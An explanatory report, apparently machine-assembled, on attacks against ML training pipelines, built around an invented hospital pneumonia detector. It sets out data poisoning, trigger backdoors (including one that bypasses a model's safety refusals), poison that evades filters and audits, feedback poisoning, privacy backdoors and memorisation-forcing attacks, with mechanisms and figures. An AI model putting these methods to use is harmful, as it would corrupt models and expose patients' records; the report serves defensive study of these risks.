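# Security and privacy risks to training data, model weights and model updates in deployed AI

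## What goes into a deployed model, and where can it be attacked?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that recognises pneumonia, engineers run a training program on many X-rays labelled with the correct diagnosis, rather than writing rules for reading an X-ray. The training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model's answers come close to the correct ones. These weights determine what the model does. Owners of a deployed model usually collect new data, train again and replace the old weights with new ones, so a deployed model is in practice a succession of versions. The training and update pipeline is the series of steps that produces these versions, from collecting data through training and release to later retraining or replacement.

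Attackers may break into a pipeline to read or copy its contents without permission, which breaches confidentiality, or to alter them without permission, which breaches integrity. They may want copies because training data often contains private records and weights can be expensive to produce. They may want to alter the data because a model draws its decision rules from it, so control over the data brings control over the rules, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand partners point out in guidance on securing AI data.

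The hospital model, an invented example, is a pneumonia detector shared by twenty hospitals. A clinician sends it a chest X-ray and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. To build it, the hospitals downloaded an open-weight base model, a general image model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. They adapted it by training it on one million pooled past scans, an average of 50,000 per hospital. A hosting vendor stores the data under contract, runs the training and operates the detector. Every month the vendor retrains it on the newest scans and on clinicians' corrections.

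### The pipeline, step by step

| Step | What the pipeline stores | Who can read it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Scans with age, sex, date and hospital | The vendor's administrators and data engineers | Upload systems at all 20 hospitals; the vendor's administrators |
| Labelling | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for each scan | Radiologists and other labelling staff, who also see the scan | The same staff |
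| Base model | A downloaded file of weights and the code to load it | Anyone, since the file is public | The upstream developer, and anyone who takes over the developer's account |
| Fine-tuning | Training code, settings, logs, half-finished weights | The vendor's engineers | The vendor's engineers; suppliers of software libraries |
| Testing | Held-back scans with labels; accuracy reports | Engineers and clinical reviewers | Engineers |
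| Release | Approved weights in a registry | Engineers and the live service | Whoever may approve a version |
| User feedback | New scans, the model's scores, corrections | The vendor's staff; each hospital for its own patients | Any clinician with a login |
| Retraining | Everything above, plus earlier versions of the weights | The automated training job and its administrators | The same |

Twenty upload systems feed the scan store, so an intruder at any one hospital can add scans to a pool that serves all of them. Read access should be narrower, but organisations often store training data in one place so that training runs can fetch it efficiently, and they keep it for later retraining, according to guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries. A single break-in at the vendor may therefore give an intruder access to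 all one million scans.

Tampering with labels is harder to notice, because changing a word or two in a label leaves the scan itself looking the same. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, lists labelling workflows among the places where intruders can bias labels and steal information. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes "clean-label" poisoning, which doesn't require control of the labels because the attacker alters only the examples.

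The hospitals know least about the base model. They have its weights but, as is common, not its training data, and any damage in those weights may carry over into every model built on them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore ask base-model developers, in their data-security guidance, to certify that their training data contained no material they knew to be compromised. This certification doesn't cover problems the developer failed to notice. Some file formats also let an attacker include malicious code that runs when an engineer loads the model. The vendor can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that the download matches what the developer posted. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, a checksum cannot reveal changes made before the file was posted.

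Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific dataset, turns the general image model into a pneumonia detector. Engineers do much of this work in notebooks, shared documents that mix code with results, and *Towards Secure MLOps* warns that these often run with broad permissions. An intruder who gets into a notebook may be able to steal data and plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Attackers can also target the training code. NIST treats control of source code as a separate attacker capability, which includes control of third-party libraries and even the random-number generator. An attacker with this control can compromise the model without altering any scans or labels.

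Before release, the vendor tests each version on scans kept out of training. This catches many ordinary failures, but it catches tampering only if the test scans are sound and include the situation the attacker targeted. An approved version then goes into a registry, the store from which the live service loads its weights. According to the survey, if an attacker can write to the registry, a compromised model can pass as an approved one, and the hospitals will receive it as a routine update.

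Release also opens the model to outsiders, since every clinician with a login can now send in a scan and read the score. NIST calls this query access, and an attacker needs nothing more for several of the privacy attacks below.

The feedback step probably has the widest write access, since hundreds of clinicians can submit corrections and few people check them individually. Under the data-security guidance, organisations should protect this feedback to the same standard as training data and repeat their testing each time new data or feedback enters the model. Retraining makes this advice pressing because a false correction submitted in March stays in the pool for the April and May training runs unless someone finds it. Each run also produces another set of weights that could be stolen.

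### The attacks

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves or leaks information. An attacker could relabel elderly patients' scans as healthy in the hospital model's training data, and the next version would tend to miss pneumonia in that age group. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add a small grey square to the corner of some pneumonia scans and label them "no pneumonia". The detector then works normally on ordinary scans but gives a low score to any scan with the square. The first published attack of this kind, from 2017, similarly used a small patch on images. Backdoors require more control than other poisoning attacks. According to NIST, they are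 the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, so someone would also have to get the grey square onto a patient's scan at the hospital.

Weight theft is copying the file of weights. The thief can then run the detector on a private machine, with no login, no query limit and no log for the vendor to inspect.

Stolen weights are a privacy risk because of memorisation, a model's retention of particular training records rather than general patterns. A detector should retain what pneumonia looks like, but it may also retain traces of one patient's unusual ribcage. Extraction is the recovery of training records from a model's outputs or weights. NIST uses that term for models that generate text or images and "reconstruction" for predictive models such as this detector, though the distinction matters little to a patient whose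 scan is recovered.

Membership inference tries to determine only whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker typically already has the scan, or something close to it, and looks for signs that the model was trained on it, such as unusually high confidence. For the hospital model, a positive result reveals that the person was a patient at one of the 20 hospitals. If the hospitals had trained only on patients from a tuberculosis clinic, the same result would strongly suggest that the person had tuberculosis.

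The hospitals could have avoided the central pool by using federated learning. Each hospital would keep its scans, train its own copy of the detector on them, and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which would combine the 20 sets of changes into one new version. No single store would then hold a million scans, but every hospital would be able to influence the model's weights directly. NIST finds that model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in attacks through suppliers.

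Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been used. It is needed when a patient withdraws consent, or when the vendor discovers that 300 scans were fakes. Deleting the files does not change the weights, which training has already adjusted to fit them. The sure way to remove the records' influence is to retrain from a clean starting point without them. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result with less computing time.

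### Who looks after what

The US health department, HHS, defines confidentiality and integrity in its summary of the rules for electronic health records. Information is confidential if it is not disclosed to unauthorised people or processes, and it has integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority. A measure can protect one property and do little for the other. Encryption, for example, makes unauthorised reading much less likely but, as HHS tells cloud companies, does not maintain integrity. An intruder who cannot read an encrypted scan may still be able to overwrite it.

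In many organisations, different teams are responsible for the two properties. A privacy office deals with who has seen a patient's record, while machine-learning engineers and clinical safety staff deal with whether the detector still finds pneumonia, which medical device rules also cover. NIST notes that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where security specialists say "confidentiality", and that these researchers use the word for leaks of weights as well as training data. NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive models puts integrity and privacy in separate circles, but its list for generative models has backdoor poisoning under both headings, so the separation already looks strained.

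The two groups also disagree about whose losses matter. Bruegger's *Integrity and confidentiality* explains that IT security usually protects the organisation's assets, whereas the data protection principle of "integrity and confidentiality" protects the people whom the data describes. A security team may therefore record stolen weights as lost intellectual property without checking whether patients' records can be recovered from them.

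The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general and prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care under a duty of secrecy. It assigns duties by role. A controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The 20 hospitals would normally be joint controllers and the vendor their processor. *Article 32 Security of processing*, which is also in the UK's version of the law, requires controllers and processors to secure the confidentiality and integrity of their systems. HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, applies to health plans, clearinghouses and most providers, which it calls "covered entities", and to their "business associates". According to HHS, the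 vendor is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted scans and has no key to read them. The upstream developer's base model is part of every version of the detector, but the developer never receives the hospitals' scans, so it ordinarily has none of these roles towards the patients.

On paper, both laws protect both properties, but they differ on what counts as a breach. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration, while HIPAA's notification rule, as HHS summarizes it, concerns information that someone has acquired, accessed, used or disclosed without permission.

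### One stolen key

Suppose the vendor keeps the whole hospital model in one cloud storage account. On Microsoft's Azure, each storage account has two access keys, and either one gives full access to all the data in the account, according to Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys*. Microsoft advises customers not to write keys into their code. If an engineer at the vendor writes one into a training script anyway, an attacker who finds the script can use the key to reach the whole model.

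The attacker first copies the scans, the labels and the current weights. This leaves the originals unchanged, so the detector works as well as before. The attacker can then test the attack on a private machine by adding the grey square to a few hundred copied scans, retraining the stolen weights, and checking that the backdoor works while overall accuracy holds up. NIST notes that access to data or weights can be crucial for stronger attacks even where the attacker cannot modify them. In this case, the same key also lets the attacker upload the altered scans and labels over the originals, and at the end of the month the vendor's own training job builds the backdoor into the next release. An attacker who didn't want to wait could overwrite the released weights directly.

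A stolen credential allows both kinds of harm only if its permissions do. A read-only key would have limited this attacker to copying. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes a real case from 2023, in which the owners of an access token had set it to "full control" instead of read-only. Outsiders could therefore view, delete and overwrite files in an account that supplied AI models for download. The problem is not limited to storage keys. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work by IBM's security researchers on three commercial machine-learning platforms, where an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and also steal data and models.

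Once the vendor notices, it can replace the key, which shuts the attacker out and cancels any temporary access tokens the attacker signed with the old one. The attacker still has the copied scans, and the altered ones stay in the store, where the next training run will use them unless someone identifies them first.

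## How little tampered data does it take to change a deployed model?

The attacker with the stolen key altered only a few hundred of the hospital model's one million scans. Experiments published in 2025 on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, suggest that a few hundred false records can be enough for many backdoors, however large the training dataset is. Earlier studies of these models usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, in which case a big enough dataset would be protected by its many honest records. Because the 2025 experiments used language models, they apply to an image model like the pneumonia detector only by analogy.

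### 250 documents

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The bigger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They trained 72 models, repeating each setup three times.

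Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce nonsense after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised the score by more than 200.

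Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, which for the same model would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of similar length. Getting 250 documents into a collection of text from the public web is far more realistic than getting 155,000 into it.

Gibberish is a mild harm, and few attackers would have much use for it. The team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

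Their fine-tuning experiment is more worrying. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model. The hospitals' vendor also fine-tunes an existing model, so this experiment is probably the closest to its situation.

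Attackers may also want a model to act on their behalf. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model's weights can lead coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) to execute malicious code.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that companies usually apply before release. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The behaviours they tested were simple, and a more complicated one might need more examples.

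### What a fixed count means for a million scans

Clean data can counteract poisoned data only if it contradicts what the poisoned data teaches. Clean records almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to remove the planted rule. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which helps the attacker.

If 250 poisoned scans were also enough to change the hospital model, they would make up 0.025% of the pool, or one scan in 4,000. The table compares this with an attack that needs 0.1% of the data. The last column shows how many randomly chosen scans the vendor would have to inspect for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned scans.

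| Scans in the pool | Share taken up by 250 poisoned scans | Poisoned scans needed at 0.1% | Random inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | 1,000 | about 12,000 |
| 2 million | 0.0125% | 2,000 | about 24,000 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 10,000 | about 120,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned scans, rather than a fixed percentage of the dataset, adding more data gives the inspector more scans to check without making the attacker poison more. The inspector may also fail to recognise a poisoned scan, because a small grey square could easily pass for a scanner mark and a wrong label for an honest mistake.

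For an average hospital, 250 scans would be only 0.5% of its share, so an intruder with access to one upload system could supply them all. The intruder could also add them gradually. At 20 false scans a month, the total would pass 250 in the thirteenth month unless someone removed them.

The figure may well not apply to a pneumonia detector, which is a different kind of model with a much narrower task. The number needed could be higher or lower, and the vendor would have to poison a test copy of its own detector to find out.

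### False medical facts

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare-quality agency. The false text made up 0.001% of the training data, or about 2,000 articles, and the resulting models produced 4.8% more harmful content, as reported in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The study did not measure injury to patients.

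A share of 0.001% is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, where 250 documents made up between 0.00016% and 0.0035% of the text. But a false claim about a treatment is diluted by all the true articles on that treatment, whereas a backdoor's trigger appears in almost no other text. So it seems unwise to assume that a fixed number of documents is enough for misinformation too.

The most popular open-source benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where part of the team works. This is probably because a benchmark score averages over many questions, few of which touch the poisoned topics. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, concludes that benchmark performance can't be the main sign that a model is safe. It recommends that developers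 also test for planted misinformation and compare a model's output with biomedical knowledge bases.

Alber and colleagues tried such a comparison using a knowledge graph, a database of accepted facts that links, for example, a drug to the diseases it treats. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to the news report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. This filter is useful for a medical chatbot, but it wouldn't work for the hospital model, which outputs only a number between 0 and 1 that can't be checked against a database of medical facts.

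### Poison that filters miss

Filtering data before training works against crude poison but can miss other kinds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested their filters on known attacks, and a filter that used a language model as a judge found every sample containing an odd trigger word. They then built a poison that the same filters missed.

Researchers told one language model, the "teacher", to favour a target such as the United Kingdom while giving short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a filter flagged as warm towards it. The remaining dataset looked like an ordinary one for teaching a model to be brief, but other models trained on it also came to favour the target. GPT-4.1, for example, named the United Kingdom in its answers to about half of a set of questions about its favourite things, while models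 trained on a clean version almost never did. Nobody has yet identified which features of the text carry the preference. The researchers suspect subtle patterns of wording that many models associate with the target.

The poison survived ten defences and a control that dropped a tenth of the samples at random. The defences included looking for unusual word frequencies, asking a language model to judge the samples, rewording every answer and searching for statistical outliers. In the tests most favourable to the defences, the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and which target it favoured. The word-frequency and judging filters still flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned samples, about as often as they flagged clean ones.

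Some defences weakened or stopped the attack in particular cases. Rewording cut the rate at which the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan, another of the four targets, from 78% to 24%. A classifier the researchers trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack completely for Stalin but not for the other three. No defence worked reliably across targets, and a real defender wouldn't know the target in advance.

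The attack also needs much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. Its success depended on the share of poisoned samples, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. In most tests every sample was poisoned, and in the version with a trigger half were. At 40%, an attacker would need to poison 400,000 of the hospital model's scans, far more than any one hospital supplies. *Phantom Transfer* therefore matters most to organisations that take a whole fine-tuning dataset from an outside supplier or have another model generate it.

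Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data came from, auditing the dataset as a whole and auditing the model after training. They also favour "white-box" methods, which examine the model's internal workings. Their own audits worked only in some cases. When they questioned the models about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the basic attack, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. Questioning was much less effective when they hid the preference behind a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

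Some encouraging evidence for white-box methods comes from an attack that edits the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdooring a capable AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Advanced AI agents picked out the abnormal edits. This success may not extend to data poisoning, because poisoning changes weights throughout a model.

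### Poisoning through user feedback

Many companies retrain their chatbots on users' ratings, which gives an ordinary user a small influence on the next version. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only type prompts and mark answers up or down. The attacker can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approve the false one whenever it comes up. The company then rewards the false statement when it next trains the model on user ratings.

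The team simulated this on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, with an invented animal called a "wag". When 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model chose the false description in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. With false financial news, adding 100 malicious ratings to 10,000 honest ones made the model choose the false version 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Here too, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. According to the researchers, this is because honest ratings mostly concern other topics, so they push the model in unrelated directions and don't cancel the attack. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

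Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is, because they show the model the false answer. When the team asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the model usually answered from what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. The attack worked better on computer code, where 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the attacker's insecure pattern after 200 malicious ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact. The effects were smaller with a second training method, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Commercial chatbots may also have safeguards that these tests did not include.

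Clinicians using the hospital model can correct labels directly, so a dishonest clinician, or someone with a clinician's password, wouldn't need the trick in *LLM Hypnosis*. But corrections arrive through individual logins, so the vendor can count how many each account submits and send a sample to a second radiologist. An account that suddenly relabeled 250 pneumonia scans as healthy should stand out, but twenty accounts with a dozen or so false corrections each might not.

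### Attacks outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models or private copies of other companies' models. Public reports of real attacks provide much less evidence, and several of those attacks probably didn't involve training.

Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who published a web page of invented claims about journalists and competitive hot-dog eating. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating them. Despite the article's title, the chatbots more likely found the page through web search than through training, since a day is very little time to retrain and release a large model. Web search probably also explains a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which a misinformation group caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to display the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.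 Removing the false page should end an attack of this kind, since the model's weights haven't changed.

According to the review for clinicians, hostile text in the documents that a medical tool looks up is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The pneumonia detector doesn't look up documents, so false web pages can't change its output this way.

OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, comes closest to reporting real training-data attacks. It describes a covert trade in China that plants false data and backdoors in large AI models. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry also describes the trade only in general terms, which is much weaker evidence than a technical investigation of one poisoned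 model.

None of these reports identifies a confirmed case of an attacker altering a deployed model's training data. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a company that had released one might not know.

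## Can tampered training data make a model reveal other people's records?

Poisoned records can change both a model's behaviour and how much it reveals about the untampered records in its training set. Someone who can only add data to a training set may therefore learn about data they have no permission to read. Organisations that assign privacy and data quality to separate teams could easily miss this leak because it starts as a data-quality problem. The evidence so far comes from researchers attacking models they trained themselves.

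### Making one record stand out

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) took the idea from cryptography, where attackers have often used the ability to alter a message to read it. Their first attack was membership inference on pictures.

The researchers added copies of the target picture with a wrong label to the training data, so the model learns to predict that label. If the owner's dataset also contains the correctly labelled picture, the model becomes noticeably more likely to give the right label, so a record that would otherwise have almost no effect has a large one. Adding many correctly labelled copies doesn't help, because the model then becomes confident about the picture whether or not the owner's dataset contained it.

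In one example, the model's confidence that a picture showed a ship was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was in the training data and between 99.98% and 100% when it wasn't, so the attacker couldn't tell the two cases apart. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies of the picture to the training data, the model's confidence in "ship" was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the original was also in the data and between 0% and 2.4% when it wasn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore meant that the original had been in the data.

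In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each training set had about 25,000 pictures. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a picture raised the share of training pictures the attack recognised from 7% to 59%, with one false alarm per 1,000 pictures that were not in the data. Ordinary pictures, which had been the safest, lost the most protection, so a patient can't rely on having an unremarkable X-ray. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, four copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%.

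In the hospital model, someone who holds a patient's scan could upload eight mislabelled copies through any of the 20 upload systems, wait for the next monthly release and check the score. In the experiments, the attack also worked with a similar picture, though somewhat less well. Nobody has tested whether eight copies would be enough among a million scans. A simple check for duplicates would catch exact copies.

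Tramèr and colleagues also tried to extract a six-digit number that they had hidden in a set of Wikipedia text. They ranked all one million possible numbers by the probability the model gave each one. Without poisoning, an attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the right number. This fell to 230 when the attacker chose unusual text to go before the number and added 64 copies of that text, followed by zeros, to the training data. Poisoning helped much less when the attacker knew the preceding text but couldn't choose it, reducing the number of guesses by a factor of roughly three or four.

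Institutions sometimes train a model jointly using secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that hide each party's data from the others. These methods don't prevent poisoning, because a dishonest party can follow every step correctly and still supply bad data. When one party supplied half the data and mislabelled it, membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) became more precise for all of the other party's records. An attacker who identified half of those records also wrongly flagged 3% of records not used in training, compared with 24% without the poisoning.

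### Base models that capture a victim's data

An attacker may not need access to the victim's dataset. The developer of the hospitals' base model never receives their scans, but a dishonest developer could build the model to store some of them during fine-tuning.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) did this with what they call data traps. A trap is a single unit inside the model that computes *w·x + b*, where *x* is the input and *w* and *b* are weights set by the attacker. The unit outputs zero unless the result is positive, and the attacker chooses the weights so that this happens very rarely. When a record activates the unit, the training step changes *b* by some amount and *w* by that amount times *x*. Dividing the change in *w* by the change in *b* therefore recovers the record. For example, if *b* falls by 0.5 and the weight for one pixel falls by 0.4, that pixel's value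 was 0.8.

Thousands of later training steps would normally overwrite this information, so Feng and Tramèr designed the trap to work only once. The step that stores the record also pushes the unit far below zero, where it stays inactive for the rest of training. The attacker later reads the finished weights, subtracts the original ones and does the division. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples this way, including recognisable grey versions of photographs and almost perfect copies of short questions.

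Their design would probably work badly on a pneumonia detector. A trap closes properly only if the model misclassifies the record that set it off, which happens with probability 1 − 1/*C* when there are *C* possible answers. That is 99% with a hundred answers but 50% with two, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Traps that stay open can ruin the model, so the researchers used fewer traps than there were possible answers. Tampering also made their models somewhat less accurate, which a careful buyer might notice.

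Reading the traps usually requires the finished weights, so this attack is more dangerous when combined with weight theft. An attacker who could only send queries could determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the data, but could recover whole images only from a small, simple model.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, studied an attacker who can only query the finished model and already has a list of candidate records. The attacker trains the base model to do unusually badly, or unusually well, on those candidates. Fine-tuning then affects the candidates in the victim's dataset differently from the others, which makes them easier to tell apart. In one test, the researchers added invented patients with rare diseases to real hospital notes. The attack raised the share of these patients they could identify as part of the dataset from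 2.4% to 93.3%, when wrongly flagging 1% of records outside it.

Wen and colleagues' attack needed detailed probabilities from the model. In a test on other personal data, limiting the output to the five most likely words cut the success rate from 87% to 45%, still far above the 5% they achieved with unrestricted output from an untampered model. They recommend checksums as a short-term defence. These would detect an altered copy of a trusted developer's model but would not protect against a dishonest developer.

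Merging models may carry a similar risk. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a "phishing" model that leaks private data after a user merges its weights with another model's.

### Copying a fine-tuning dataset

Attackers can extract more from language models because these models can output whole records. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to respond to a special instruction containing an opening word by repeating a user's question from the training data that began with that word. They then fine-tuned the models on new data, as a customer would, and the same instruction produced questions from the new data. In the most successful realistic test, they recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word. The figure reached 94.9% when they knew every opening word and how many questions started with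 it.

The attack depends on a common setting in fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict the user's question as well as the answer. Training only on the answers should therefore remove much of the risk, at least of exposing the questions.

These recovery rates may not be typical. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) repeated the attack on other datasets and recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of the questions almost word for word. It used three passes over the training data rather than five, which may explain part of the difference.

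In Furukawa and Oprea's own attack, the attacker contributes a small number of examples to a dataset that a company collects from its users, and needs no control over the base model. Some of these examples show the model answering a request for "a question about" some topic with an actual question from the dataset. The model learns to do the same with other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, the share of questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

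The poisoned examples look like ordinary contributions. The best filter tested caught 39% of them, and almost two-thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The datasets contained maths and coding problems, so a leak would mainly have caused commercial harm. In a chatbot fine-tuned on patients' messages, the same method could expose private questions, although the attacker could choose only the topic, not the patient.

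### Forcing a model to memorise an unknown secret

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets a particular person's secret, such as a US Social Security number. The attacker has never seen the secret and knows only the wording around it, such as "SSN number for Alice is".

The method relies on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. Training lowers the loss on the training data. The probability *P* that the model produces a given text follows directly from the loss:

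*P* = exp(−loss)

A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, and a loss of 6 to about 0.25%.

A model trained on many records like Alice's may learn only that nine digits come next. It then gives a great many numbers a similar, tiny probability, which reveals nothing about Alice. To prevent this, the attacker adds about 100 decoys with the same wording but random numbers. The attacker makes training raise the loss on these decoys, while training on Alice's real record lowers the loss on the true number. The model can no longer do well by treating all nine-digit numbers alike, so it has to give the true one a higher probability. The attacker never needs to know the number, because the victim's data already contains it.

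In symbols, the poisoned training program minimises

(total loss on real records) − *α* × (total loss on decoys),

where *α* sets the strength of the attack. If the attack works, the true number sits at the bottom of a narrow dip, with much higher losses all around it. The researchers measure the dip with a local sensitivity score:

score = (average loss around the candidate − loss at the candidate) ÷ loss at the candidate

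Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the true number and averages 6 for numbers that differ from it by a digit or so. The score is then (6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 11. A wrong number with a loss of 6, whose neighbours also average 6, has a score of 0.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of access:

- **Control over training.** The attacker can add records and change the loss calculation, but can't take the private data or the finished weights. A dishonest engineer might have this access.
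- **Data only.** The attacker can contribute records but can't change how training treats them. To get round this, the attacker puts a short string of specially chosen words before each decoy, so that ordinary training on it moves the weights in roughly the direction that raises the decoy's loss. Finding these words requires a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's.
- **One participant in federated learning.** The attacker runs one of ten institutions and can do anything in its own local training. The secret belongs to another institution.

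For each model, the researchers planted 100 invented secrets. The table shows how many of them the model had a more than 10% chance of producing on each attempt. At 10%, ten attempts give the attacker about a 65% chance of seeing the secret. The language models had between 82 million and 13 billion weights. The vision-language models, which take both images and text, learned from medical forms containing identity, card or phone numbers.

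| Attacker's access | Language models, before | Language models, after | Vision-language models, before | Vision-language models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over training | 0–15% | 100% | 1–7% | 91–100% |
| Data only | 0–15% | 92–100% | 1–7% | 91–98% |
| One of ten federated participants | 0–23% | 97–100% | 1–9% | 86–100% |

Scores on standard reasoning tests changed little for most of the language models, so routine accuracy checks would probably not reveal the attack. In the federated tests, two of the four defences failed to exclude the malicious participant. A third, MESAS, excluded the attacker along with several honest participants. The fourth, AlignIns, which compares the direction of each participant's update with the overall direction, excluded only the attacker. The researchers didn't test AlignIns against an attacker trying to evade it.

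The attacker still has to know the wording around the secret, including the person's name, and needs a separate set of decoys for each person. In a data-only test, 50 decoys had little effect, while 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100 because they raised the surrounding losses too much. Targeting 100 people took 10,000 decoys, which made up the malicious participant's entire dataset in the federated vision-language test. The models in the centralised tests also went through their training data 20 times, which encourages memorisation even without an attack.

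It is also unclear how well the results would hold for newer and larger models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared other kinds of fine-tuning attack under the same conditions and found that their success depended heavily on the model. For example, attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones.

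The pneumonia detector outputs only a score, so it can't print an identity number. The danger would be greater if the hospitals' vendor also trained an assistant to read patient forms and answer questions about them.

### Does differential privacy stop the attack?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a number called epsilon, on how much one record can change a model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and then adds random noise. A smaller epsilon means a stricter limit. Formally, for any result an attacker might obtain,

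probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + *δ*,

where *ε* is epsilon and *δ* is a very small allowance for failure. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the limit applies whatever else is in the dataset, including poison.

Al Mamun and colleagues claim to have got past DP-SGD, although it did stop the poisoned model from producing the secret number directly. They listed candidate numbers, measured the model's loss on each candidate and its neighbours, and ranked the candidates by local sensitivity score. In some runs, the true number ranked first.

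To use this method, an attacker must be able to submit any text and get back its loss, or the probabilities needed to calculate it. An ordinary chatbot user, who gets only written answers, doesn't have this access.

The test used one small language model, GPT-2 Small, and one nine-digit secret. These results are for the poisoned model. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts new text, and it was 0.68 for an unpoisoned model with almost no noise.

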